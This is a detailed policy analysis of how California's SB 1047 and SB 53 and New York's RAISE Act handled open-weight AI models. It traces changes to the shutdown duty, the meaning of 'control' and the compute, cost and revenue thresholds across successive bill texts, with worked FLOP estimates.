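# Open-source objections and accommodations in California and New York frontier AI bills

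## Open-weight models and the three bills

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California and New York worked on three bills to regulate developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. California's SB 1047 passed both houses, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The other two became law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three concern rare and very large harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone build. Much of the dispute over the bills was about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Critics argued that SB 1047 would make publishing such models impossible or too risky, and legislators rewrote many clauses in response.

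### What weights are and what publishing them allows

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. The final text of SB 1047, which the online archive AGORA keeps under *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, defined a "model weight" as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A large language model has billions of weights, which are close to random before training. The training program shows the model a piece of text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting weights are saved in a file. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware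 can run the model.

Engineers measure the work of training in FLOP, a count of single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. A common approximation for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of the 10^26 at which the three bills draw their main line. Legislators chose this measure as a stand-in for ability. In the analysis that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) wrote of SB 1047, the bill's author explained that average performance rises predictably with training FLOP, though performance on any one task does so less reliably.

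Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, which changes its weights. It can take far less compute than the original training. Fine-tuning the same 70-billion-weight model on ten million tokens of new text would take about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, around a millionth of the original amount. Altering a large model may therefore be easily within reach of someone who could never afford to train one from scratch.

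Most people use a model through a company's servers, which run the model and return only its answers, so users never have access to the weights. Because every request passes through its servers, the company can keep records, screen questions and answers with separate programs, close abusive accounts, quickly replace the model with a corrected version, or shut it off. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but they still run it on their own machines and under their own rules.

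A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls over every downloaded copy. Downloaders can share the file, fine-tune the model, or build it into other software. They can run it on their own hardware, where the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. They can also remove the safeguards. A model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, usually comes from weight changes made late in training, and more training can change those weights again. Downloaders also have no obligation to run the screening programs used around a hosted model. SB 1047 covered such changes under the term "post-training modification", which included fine-tuning, access to new tools or data, combination with other software, and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model".

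No one can recall an open-weight model after its developer publishes the weights. The developer can delete its own copy and ask the hosting site to remove the page, but other people's copies will still run without contacting the developer, and anyone who has one can publish the model again. A licence can forbid certain uses, and the developer can sue violators if it can find them, but the model will still run for them. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw a month after release, the developer can at most publish a better version and hope that people switch.

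The lack of control is also much of the attraction. A hospital can run a downloaded model on patient records that it would never send to an outside company. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that many small startups build products on published models because they cannot afford to train their own, and that the model Meta had released had been downloaded more than a million times. Supporters add that more people examining a model will catch more of its faults. They usually call the practice "open source", a term from software, but "open-weight" is more exact because a developer may publish the weights and keep the training data and code private.

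### The bills, their sponsors and their votes

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its "sponsors", which in California are the outside groups that promote a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. The final version required the developer of a model above certain thresholds to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut the model down and test it before release. It forbade release if an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" remained. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage by specified means, or comparably grave harm.

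The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended text by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to the action history on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's page for the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) gives the same counts. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine over a summer in which Wiener mostly made concessions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its focus on the largest models.

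Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires "large frontier developers", the richest of the companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Every developer above that compute threshold must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law does not ban releasing models, but it covers open-weight models because the enacted text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, counts making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deploying it.

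Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored New York's bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March 2025, and both houses passed it on 12 June, according to Plural Policy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. That text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a written safety protocol and, like SB 1047, barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

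The RAISE Act did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December 2025. She signed it on 19 December, on condition that the legislature change it through a chapter amendment. Reinvent Albany, in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), describes a chapter amendment as a bill that the legislature agrees to pass in exchange for the governor's signature on an earlier bill, amending the same law. It can make small technical changes to the earlier bill or alter its basic intent. Hochul complained in her approval message that the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Berman and Oberfield reported in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025).

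Hochul's amendment replaces the whole article that the RAISE Act had added to state law, according to the New York State Senate's text. The Senate passed it on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The rewritten act requires disclosures much like those of SB 53 and drops the ban on release. It still differs from California's law in some ways. For example, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California, as the law firm Wiley noted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Comments on the RAISE Act from 2025 mostly concern the June 2025 text, which differs a good deal from the law that developers will face in 2027.

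### The successive texts of SB 1047

SB 1047 has the same problem, but worse. FastDemocracy lists twelve dated texts between February and September 2024, and the header of the final bill in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* lists the same dates. A criticism that was accurate one month could be false the next. The March text, for example, required developers to certify a judgment about a model's safety under penalty of perjury before they trained it. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, so a complaint about it that was accurate in April was wrong by September.

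Small changes in wording also narrowed the restriction on release. The official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that the July text forbade releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. In August this became "will cause or materially enable".

The date of each letter therefore matters. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, published a coalition's letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee in May, when the latest text before the committee was that of 30 April. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August, asking for changes so that the bill would not harm the open-source community. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that trains open models, and Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing weights. Their letter addressed the 3 July text, which the Legislature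 replaced eleven days after they wrote.

These are the texts that matter most for the dispute:

| Text (2024) | Place in the bill's history |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener's original bill |
| 20 March | First amended text, with certification under penalty of perjury and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division |
| 30 April | Latest text before the Senate Appropriations Committee when the coalition wrote in May |
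| 16 May | The text that the Senate passed on 21 May |
| 5 June | Wiener's own amendments, at the start of the Assembly stage |
| 20 June | Amendments from the Assembly privacy committee, which removed an exemption from most duties and added outside audits from 2028 |
| 3 July | Amendments from the Assembly Judiciary Committee; the text in print when Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote |
| 19 August | Removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause; brought audits forward to 2026 |
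| 22 August | Last amendments, on the Assembly floor |
| 3 September | Enrolled text, the final copy for the governor |

Commentators often refer to the 19 August text of SB 1047 as the "August 15 amendments", because the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the changes on the 15th and the Assembly entered them in the bill four days later. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund used the earlier date in the title of the sponsor's summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

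### The general objection

Open-source advocates' core complaint stayed the same through all these versions. They objected that legislators had written the duties for a company that controls its model, and that such duties do not fit a company that has given its model away. In an open letter reported by Bloomberg Law, the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many startups, argued that the bill would penalise companies for opening up their models even though they have little or no control over what happens once somebody else has downloaded them. The coalition letter that SIIA published made a similar point about liability for downstream uses.

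According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the March text of SB 1047 gave developers a continuing duty to re-evaluate their safeguards, as far as was reasonably necessary to ensure that users could not remove or bypass them. A company that hosts its model can do this every day by watching for new ways around the safeguards and blocking them. Once a model is on thousands of private machines, its developer can do almost nothing to fulfil that duty for those copies.

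The objection is much weaker against some duties than against others. An open-weight developer can write a safety protocol, test a model before release and guard the weights until then as well as any other company. Duties that continue after release are harder to meet, as is any rule that makes the legality of a release depend on what third parties may later do with the model. Even there, the inability to recall published weights can count against the objection, since a developer who cannot correct a mistake after release has more reason to take care beforehand.

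Wiener accepted part of the criticism. He said the shutdown provision applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised amendments to clarify this, the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *Wiener*. By September the drafters had added the words "controlled by the developer" to several duties, including shutdown, cybersecurity and reporting incidents involving modified copies. They did not add those words to the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm, which covered modified copies the developer no longer held.

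## The shutdown duty and copies a developer no longer holds

Before training a covered model, meaning one above SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The enrolled text in AGORA let developers choose the conditions in which they would shut a model down and required them to describe those conditions in their safety protocols. In choosing them, developers had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid whose operators had come to rely on the model.

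A developer cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Even if it published the weights with a program that had an off switch, users could load them into a different program. If the definition of a full shutdown included downloaded copies, no developer could publish weights and still meet the duty.

### From "a person" to "a developer"

The version of the bill that the Senate passed in May 2024 defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer and storage device "within the custody, control, or possession of a person". This included machines "remotely provided by agreement", such as rented servers. The bill defined "person" as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group, and the clause did not limit the term to the developer. Read literally, the clause required a developer to be able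 to stop a model even on the computer of a hobbyist who had downloaded a copy, which open-source developers called a kill switch.

Wiener's amendments of 5 June replaced "a person" with the original developer and anyone who operated a "computing cluster", the bill's term for a very large set of networked machines. They also exempted models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. A standard licence that anyone can accept by downloading the file fits that description. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives both the old and new wording.

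Many people run downloaded models on rented machines, which may belong to a cluster operator. Without the exception, the original developer would still have needed a way to stop the copies on those machines. But the exception mentioned only a "covered model", whereas the main definition also named derivative models, so it did not clearly apply to a fine-tuned copy on a rented cluster. It also fitted badly with a licence under which only the largest companies have to ask permission. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusions were needlessly hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient", and that developers would still have to build shutdown capabilities into the models themselves.

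The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted that complaint in its June analysis and rewrote the definition of a full shutdown. The text of 20 June defined it as stopping a covered model, its training, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer", and removed the licence exception. The committee's analysts explained that developers could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, so being able to halt jobs in a data centre would be enough. They assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

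The definition still did not limit "a covered model" to copies the developer controlled. This gap was probably harmless, because the limit did apply to derivatives and the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. The drafters had closed the gap by the enrolled text of 3 September, in which the definition covered training, "a covered model controlled by a developer" and all derivatives "controlled by a developer".

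The June rewrite also widened the shutdown duty in one respect. Until then, a developer was exempt if it could give reasonable assurance that its model did not have, and would not come close to having, what the bill called hazardous capabilities. The committee removed this exemption, so every covered model needed a shutdown capability, even if its developer believed it was harmless. The narrower definition still mattered much more to open-weight developers, because they could now comply by controlling their own machines.

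Critics then relied more on other clauses. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that large open models would remain hard to develop or use in California because developers had to prevent downstream modifications. The committee's cybersecurity clause required protection against unsafe modifications, but it covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. The objection applied more strongly to the separate duty to put safeguards in place against critical harm, which had no such limit.

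### Was the narrower meaning there from the start?

According to Transformer, Wiener maintained that the shutdown provision had always applied only to models in the developer's possession. He presented the amendments as clarifications. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, had read the earlier text the same way.

There is a good argument for that reading. If "a person" meant anyone, the phrase about custody, control or possession would have excluded little more than government machines, because nearly every other computer belongs to a person under the bill's definition. Courts generally try to avoid readings that make words useless. The mention of machines provided "by agreement" also makes more sense if the drafters had one company in mind and wanted to include the servers it rents.

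But the bill's word for the company that owed the duty was "developer", and the definition did not use it. The drafters could have been more specific, as they were in the cybersecurity clause of the 5 June text, which referred to weights escaping "from the developer's custody". Lawyers usually assume that different words in a statute mean different things. A company deciding whether to publish a model that had cost more than $100 million could not safely have relied on the sponsor's explanation.

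The 5 June amendment is harder to reconcile with Wiener's account. If a full shutdown had only concerned the developer's own copies, the bill would not have needed an exception for copies that others held under a public licence. Even after the amendment, a developer that negotiated a licence with a cloud company still had to be able to stop the model on that company's cluster. Wiener may well have intended the narrow meaning throughout, but the text did not make it clear until 20 June. Most of the problem for open weights had gone by the 5 June version, but Mowshowitz still went a little too far in calling it "Obvious Nonsense" to say that the version posed a problem.

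### What counted as control

The enrolled bill did not define "control". The word could mean a practical ability to stop a copy, or a legal right to make its holder stop it. The second meaning is familiar from lawsuits, where parties must produce documents in their "possession, custody, or control", which can include papers they have a right to demand from someone else. The May and 5 June definitions used all three nouns, while the enrolled definition used only "control".

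The table applies the successive definitions to five kinds of copy. The column for May uses the broad reading that critics feared.

| Copy | May 2024 text | 5 June text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served only through an API | Included | Included | Included |
| Licensed to a cloud partner under a negotiated contract | Included | Included if on a computing cluster | Depends on the contract |
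| Stolen | Included | Included if on a computing cluster | Not included |
| Downloaded from a public hub under a standard licence | Included | Not included | Not included |
| Fine-tuned by a stranger | Included | Unclear if on a computing cluster, otherwise not included | Not included |

An API lets customers' programs send requests to a company's servers. A company that offers its model only through an API controls the model in both senses, even if it rents the servers, because it can end the jobs running on them. A shutdown cuts off every customer at once, so the provision about disrupting critical infrastructure mattered most in this case.

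When a developer licenses a model to a cloud partner, the partner holds the weights in its own data centres. If the contract lets the developer suspend the licence at any time and obliges the partner to stop, the developer has legal control. To act promptly, it would also need either a technical means of cutting off the model or a partner who responds quickly. If the contract gives the partner a permanent right to run the model as it likes, the developer has neither legal nor practical control. Developers could therefore have reduced their own duty by agreeing to contracts that gave up their power to intervene. Section 22606 of the bill voided contract terms that shifted liability for a violation to a customer, but a term that only gives up the right of suspension does not obviously do that.

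After a theft, the developer still has a legal right to its weights, but that right is of little use against an unknown thief, and a court would be unlikely to call it control. The bill dealt with theft through other duties, which required the developer to protect the weights beforehand, including against sophisticated attackers, and to report a theft to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

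A developer that posts weights on a public hub would have complied with SB 1047 as long as it could switch off the copies it ran itself. This gave open-source advocates what they had asked for, but a "full" shutdown of a popular open-weight model could leave thousands of copies in use. Mowshowitz made this point in June, arguing that open-weight models could not meet the safety need behind the clause and that legislators had responded by exempting them from it.

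A copy fine-tuned by a stranger was also outside the original developer's control. The stranger had no shutdown duty either, unless the fine-tuning was extensive enough to make them a developer under the bill. So usually no one was required to be able to shut down such a copy, except perhaps the owner of the machines it ran on.

The final definition referred to derivatives controlled by "a developer", while neighbouring clauses used "the developer". Taken literally, it would have included a copy held by a rival company that had trained its own covered model. A court would almost certainly have read "a developer" as the developer who owed the duty, but the drafters had kept the indefinite article that caused the problem with "a person".

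### The cluster operator's switch

Although the developer's shutdown duty covered only copies it controlled, another shutdown provision could still affect users of open weights. Section 22604 regulated companies that rent out computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model, the operator had to collect identifying information, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and keep records for seven years. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources used "to train or operate models under the customer's control".

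The clause could have applied to a model that was not a covered model and that the customer had not trained. For example, it could have covered a company that downloaded an open-weight model and ran it for a huge number of users on a rented cluster. The cluster's operator would have had to be able to stop that copy, even though the original developer had no control over it.

Very few customers would have processed enough tokens to qualify. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a customer using a model with 70 billion weights would have to process about 7 × 10^14 tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. However, the bill did not specify a period, and the clause might have referred to the computing capacity a customer rented, regardless of how they used it. In that case, a customer who rented most of a cluster for a few days might have qualified.

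The drafters widened the operator's shutdown provision while narrowing the developer's. The 5 June text required operators to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". Two weeks later, the committee removed those words and extended the clause to resources used to train or operate customers' models. The enrolled bill did not state when an operator should carry out a shutdown. The clause's use of "full shutdown" also did not match the bill's definition, which covered only training and copies controlled by a developer. If a court had applied that definition strictly, the clause might not have reached a customer who merely ran someone else's model.

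An operator that broke the rules faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. The clause would probably have changed little for users, since a cloud company can already cut off the machines it rents out.

### Shutdown and deletion by court order

The June text also explicitly allowed courts, at the Attorney General's request, to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a covered model and its weights. According to the committee's analysis, these remedies were available only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

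After the last amendments, on 22 August, the list of remedies no longer included shutdown or deletion. The enrolled bill still allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" and any other relief the court considered appropriate, so a judge could have ordered a company to stop running a model or to delete its own copies. The requirement of harm or imminent danger now applied to the main civil penalty instead of to injunctions. The changes therefore did not clearly reduce what a court could order. Under either version, though, an order to delete the developer's own copies would have had limited effect if the model had already been published.

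### The disclosure that SB 53 nearly required

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did not revive the shutdown duty, but in July 2025 the committee that had rewritten the definition in SB 1047 added a milder version. The bill already required large developers to publish a safety protocol. The amendment required the protocol to state whether the developer could promptly shut down copies of models "owned and controlled by the large developer". A developer that could not do so would only have had to disclose that.

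The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for the 16 July hearing, acknowledged that developers do not control published models and so cannot fully shut them down. It therefore limited the disclosure to developers who kept control. This spared open-weight developers a question with an obvious answer, but it also meant they did not have to state in their protocols that no one could recall the model.

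The requirement lasted about seven weeks. The Assembly put the committee's amendments into the bill on 17 July and amended it again on 2 and 5 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September text, still described the disclosure. This is weak evidence that the disclosure was still in the bill, because the passage repeats the July analysis almost word for word.

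The 5 September text replaced the safety protocols with "frontier AI frameworks" and simplified what they had to contain. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September, lists the topics a framework must cover, and shutdown is not among them. Its list of changes made to meet opponents' concerns does not mention the shutdown disclosure either. Legislators most likely dropped the disclosure in the 5 September rewrite, and had certainly dropped it by 11 September.

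A duty on cluster operators to check their customers may have disappeared at the same time. The floor analysis of the 2 September text mentioned this duty, without a shutdown switch, but the summary of the 5 September text in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) did not.

The Legislature did not amend the bill again before Newsom signed it on 29 September, so the 5 September text became law. It requires large frontier developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They can mention a shutdown capability in that description, but they do not have to have one or disclose whether they do.

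## Compute, cost and revenue thresholds

Like most duties in the three bills, the shutdown duty applied only above certain thresholds, so an open-weight developer first had to check whether the bill covered it. Legislators paired the main threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a second test, based first on benchmark performance, then on training cost, and later on company revenue.

| Text | Newly trained models covered | Developers covered |
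|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar expected performance on common benchmarks | Any |
| SB 1047, from 5 June 2024 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of compute | Any |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of compute | Those with over $100 million of total compute spending on such models |
| SB 53, as enacted | Over 10^26 FLOP | All, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
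| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP | All, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |

### The benchmark test

The March 2024 text of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), it also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on commonly used benchmarks. The bill could therefore cover a model even if its developer trained it efficiently and spent little.

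Open-source developers had reason to worry about the March text's performance test, because many of them try to match large models with small ones. If a small lab had trained a 70-billion-weight model with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and, thanks to well-chosen data, it scored as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the March text would have covered it. The lab could hardly have known this in time, because the bill's first duties applied before training and a model can't be scored until it has been trained. Scores are also an uneven guide to ability. A developer can raise them by training on similar questions, so the bill might have covered a model that was good at answering such questions and little else.

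The test also lacked a clear reference year. The March text included "in 2024", but the committee explained that the phrase had been left in by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove it. If developers had to compare a new model with the 10^26-FLOP models of 2024, the bill would have covered more small models every year as training methods improved. If they had to compare it with models from its own year, the standard would have risen by an amount no one could have known in advance.

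The 5 June text dropped the benchmark test. It covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that compute cost more than $100 million, based on the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud prices when training began. Companies that owned their chips also had to use market prices. A developer could calculate both numbers from its training plan, so it would know before training began whether the bill applied.

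In exchange, the bill lost its only way of covering a capable model that was cheap to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its June 2024 analysis that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the compute threshold, and that better data and designs might one day let a model trained with 10^25 FLOP cause a critical harm. Newsom made a related complaint about smaller models when he vetoed the bill.

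### Where the line fell in 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as an open-weight model in July 2024, while the Assembly was considering SB 1047. It has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

a little over a third of the threshold. To take a model of that size over the line, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

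The cost test depends on the price and speed of the chips, called GPUs. Suppose a GPU rents for $2 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40% of the peak speed of the Nvidia H100, a common training chip in 2024. Then 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69.4 million GPU-hours.

A cluster of 16,000 GPUs would need about six months, at a cost of roughly $139 million. At the same rates, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $53 million, so it was well below both thresholds.

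At $2 an hour, any model above 10^26 FLOP also passes the cost test, which therefore makes no difference. This changes when the price falls below about $1.44 an hour, because 69.4 million GPU-hours then cost less than $100 million. If *p* is the hourly price in dollars and the speed stays the same, the amount of compute that makes a model covered is

the larger of 10^26 and (1.44 × 10^26) ÷ *p*.

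At $1 an hour, for example, a developer could use up to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP without training a covered model.

Faster computation has the same effect as cheaper hardware. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and SB 1047 counted each operation once whatever its precision. A developer that trained in 8-bit and got 8 × 10^14 operations per second for the same $2 an hour would have paid only $69 million for 10^26 FLOP. Its threshold would have been 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP even at 2024 prices. The bill also adjusted the $100 million for inflation from 2026, so increasingly large training runs would have gone uncovered as computing became cheaper.

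### From training cost to company revenue

New York's June 2025 bill kept SB 1047's compute and cost tests for models and added a test of the developer's total compute spending. The New York State Senate's text defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The spending test added almost nothing for newly trained models, since one model above the cost threshold already took its developer past $100 million. It mattered mainly for companies with models distilled from larger ones, because the bill covered distilled models at a much lower cost. Only final training runs counted, so a developer could leave out experiments and failed attempts.

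SB 53 dropped the training-cost threshold. Anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or starts training one and intends to use that much, is a frontier developer. The compute total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes the developer makes. A company that keeps improving one model may therefore exceed the threshold even if no single training run does. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

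In September 2025, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, a change the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed among those made to meet opponents' concerns. This moved a company with $300 million in revenue from the full set of duties to the lighter set. New York's amended act has the same compute and revenue thresholds, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows.

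Falling compute prices would eventually have taken models out of SB 1047's scope, but they bring more developers under SB 53, because its threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies regardless of cost. At the GPU speed assumed above, a training run just over that threshold would cost about $35 million if the price of a GPU-hour fell to 50 cents. Many organisations that SB 1047 would not have covered could afford that, though SB 53's revenue test exempts most of them from the heavier duties.

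The revenue threshold benefits start-ups most. Investment does not count as revenue, so a company could raise $2 billion, spend it on training a model well above 10^26 FLOP and publish the weights without becoming a large frontier developer. Even if its revenue later passes the threshold, the heavier duties begin only in the following year. A start-up that a large company controls does not benefit in this way, because the parent's revenue counts towards the threshold.

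SB 53's definitions have no exception for nonprofits and do not say whether donations and grants count as gross revenue. If donations and grants do not count, a research charity that publishes a very large model would have only the lighter duties, unless it controlled, or was controlled by, a high-revenue company. Unlike SB 53, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending bill, exempts academic research on AI models at accredited universities in the state, along with Empire AI, a public computing consortium.

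Neither law exempts Chinese developers, and both count worldwide revenue. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, takes in more than $100 billion a year, so it would be a large frontier developer as soon as it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek has much less revenue of its own, but its founder also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose revenue would count too. Collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be harder than establishing that the law covers it.

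New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. California's has no explicit territorial limit and may therefore reach developers elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The difference is probably small for open-weight models, because someone in New York is likely to run a model that anyone can download.

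These rules matter only to developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, and it is unclear whether any open-weight model had passed that level by late 2026. Developers often keep their compute figures secret, and the number of weights can be a poor guide to training compute. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, a smaller model.

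### Does compute still track ability?

A compute threshold has practical advantages that few other measures share. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and the estimate does not depend on which benchmark they choose. The threshold also spares people who could never afford a training run that large, including nearly everyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model. SB 53's criteria for a good definition favor determinations that are early, simple and verifiable by outsiders. A compute threshold does well on the first two.

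Outsiders can misjudge whether a model's training compute exceeds the legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov described having estimated that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic disclosed more information in December 2026, Nesov concluded that some of them had probably used less than 10^26.

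Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. These included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and many used "considerably less". According to backslashN, the figures include reinforcement learning, so they are roughly comparable with SB 53's count, though it is unclear whether Anthropic added up successive versions of a model as the law does.

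Under California's SB 53, Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, since its revenue is far above the threshold and Nesov thinks its Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP. But most of the law's duties apply to individual frontier models. For a model below the compute threshold, a developer need not publish a transparency report, apply its safety framework or report incidents. SB 53 may therefore not have covered most of the year's releases from Anthropic, one of the leading companies. An open-weight developer that matched those models using no more compute could publish its weights without any duty under the act.

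The benchmark test in the March 2024 version of SB 1047 might well have covered such models. Open-source developers had good reasons to dislike the test, but by 2026 its removal had left a large gap in coverage.

Better algorithms explain much of this. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary that otherwise praises SB 53, warned that a fixed compute threshold would miss new models that were just as powerful and still flag older, inefficient ones. It said that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26-FLOP model from March 2024 with about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Recent progress may have been faster. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 alone cut the compute needed to about a third.

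Distillation widens the gap between a model's counted training compute and its ability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model inherits some of the large one's ability. SB 53's compute count does not explicitly include the larger model's training, and a distilled model can stay far below 10^26 FLOP.

Computation at run time does not count toward a model's training total. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. For a model with 70 billion weights, a 200-token answer takes about 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP, and one with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as much. The extra computation can make the model much better at hard problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models.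 Excluding run-time computation is only partly a gap in the law, since SB 53 does count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason.

Some evidence supports the use of compute thresholds. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If that pattern is common, a hobbyist who copies the leading companies' methods still cannot catch up with them, and compute remains a good way to tell small developers from large ones. But a company that trains with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would get most of the benefit and still be below the threshold.

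The most dangerous abilities may also need more compute than most of the 2026 Claude models used. Nesov estimates that if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer using the newest methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. By that estimate, the threshold was about right for the strongest models of 2026 but would be too high after another threefold reduction in the compute needed.

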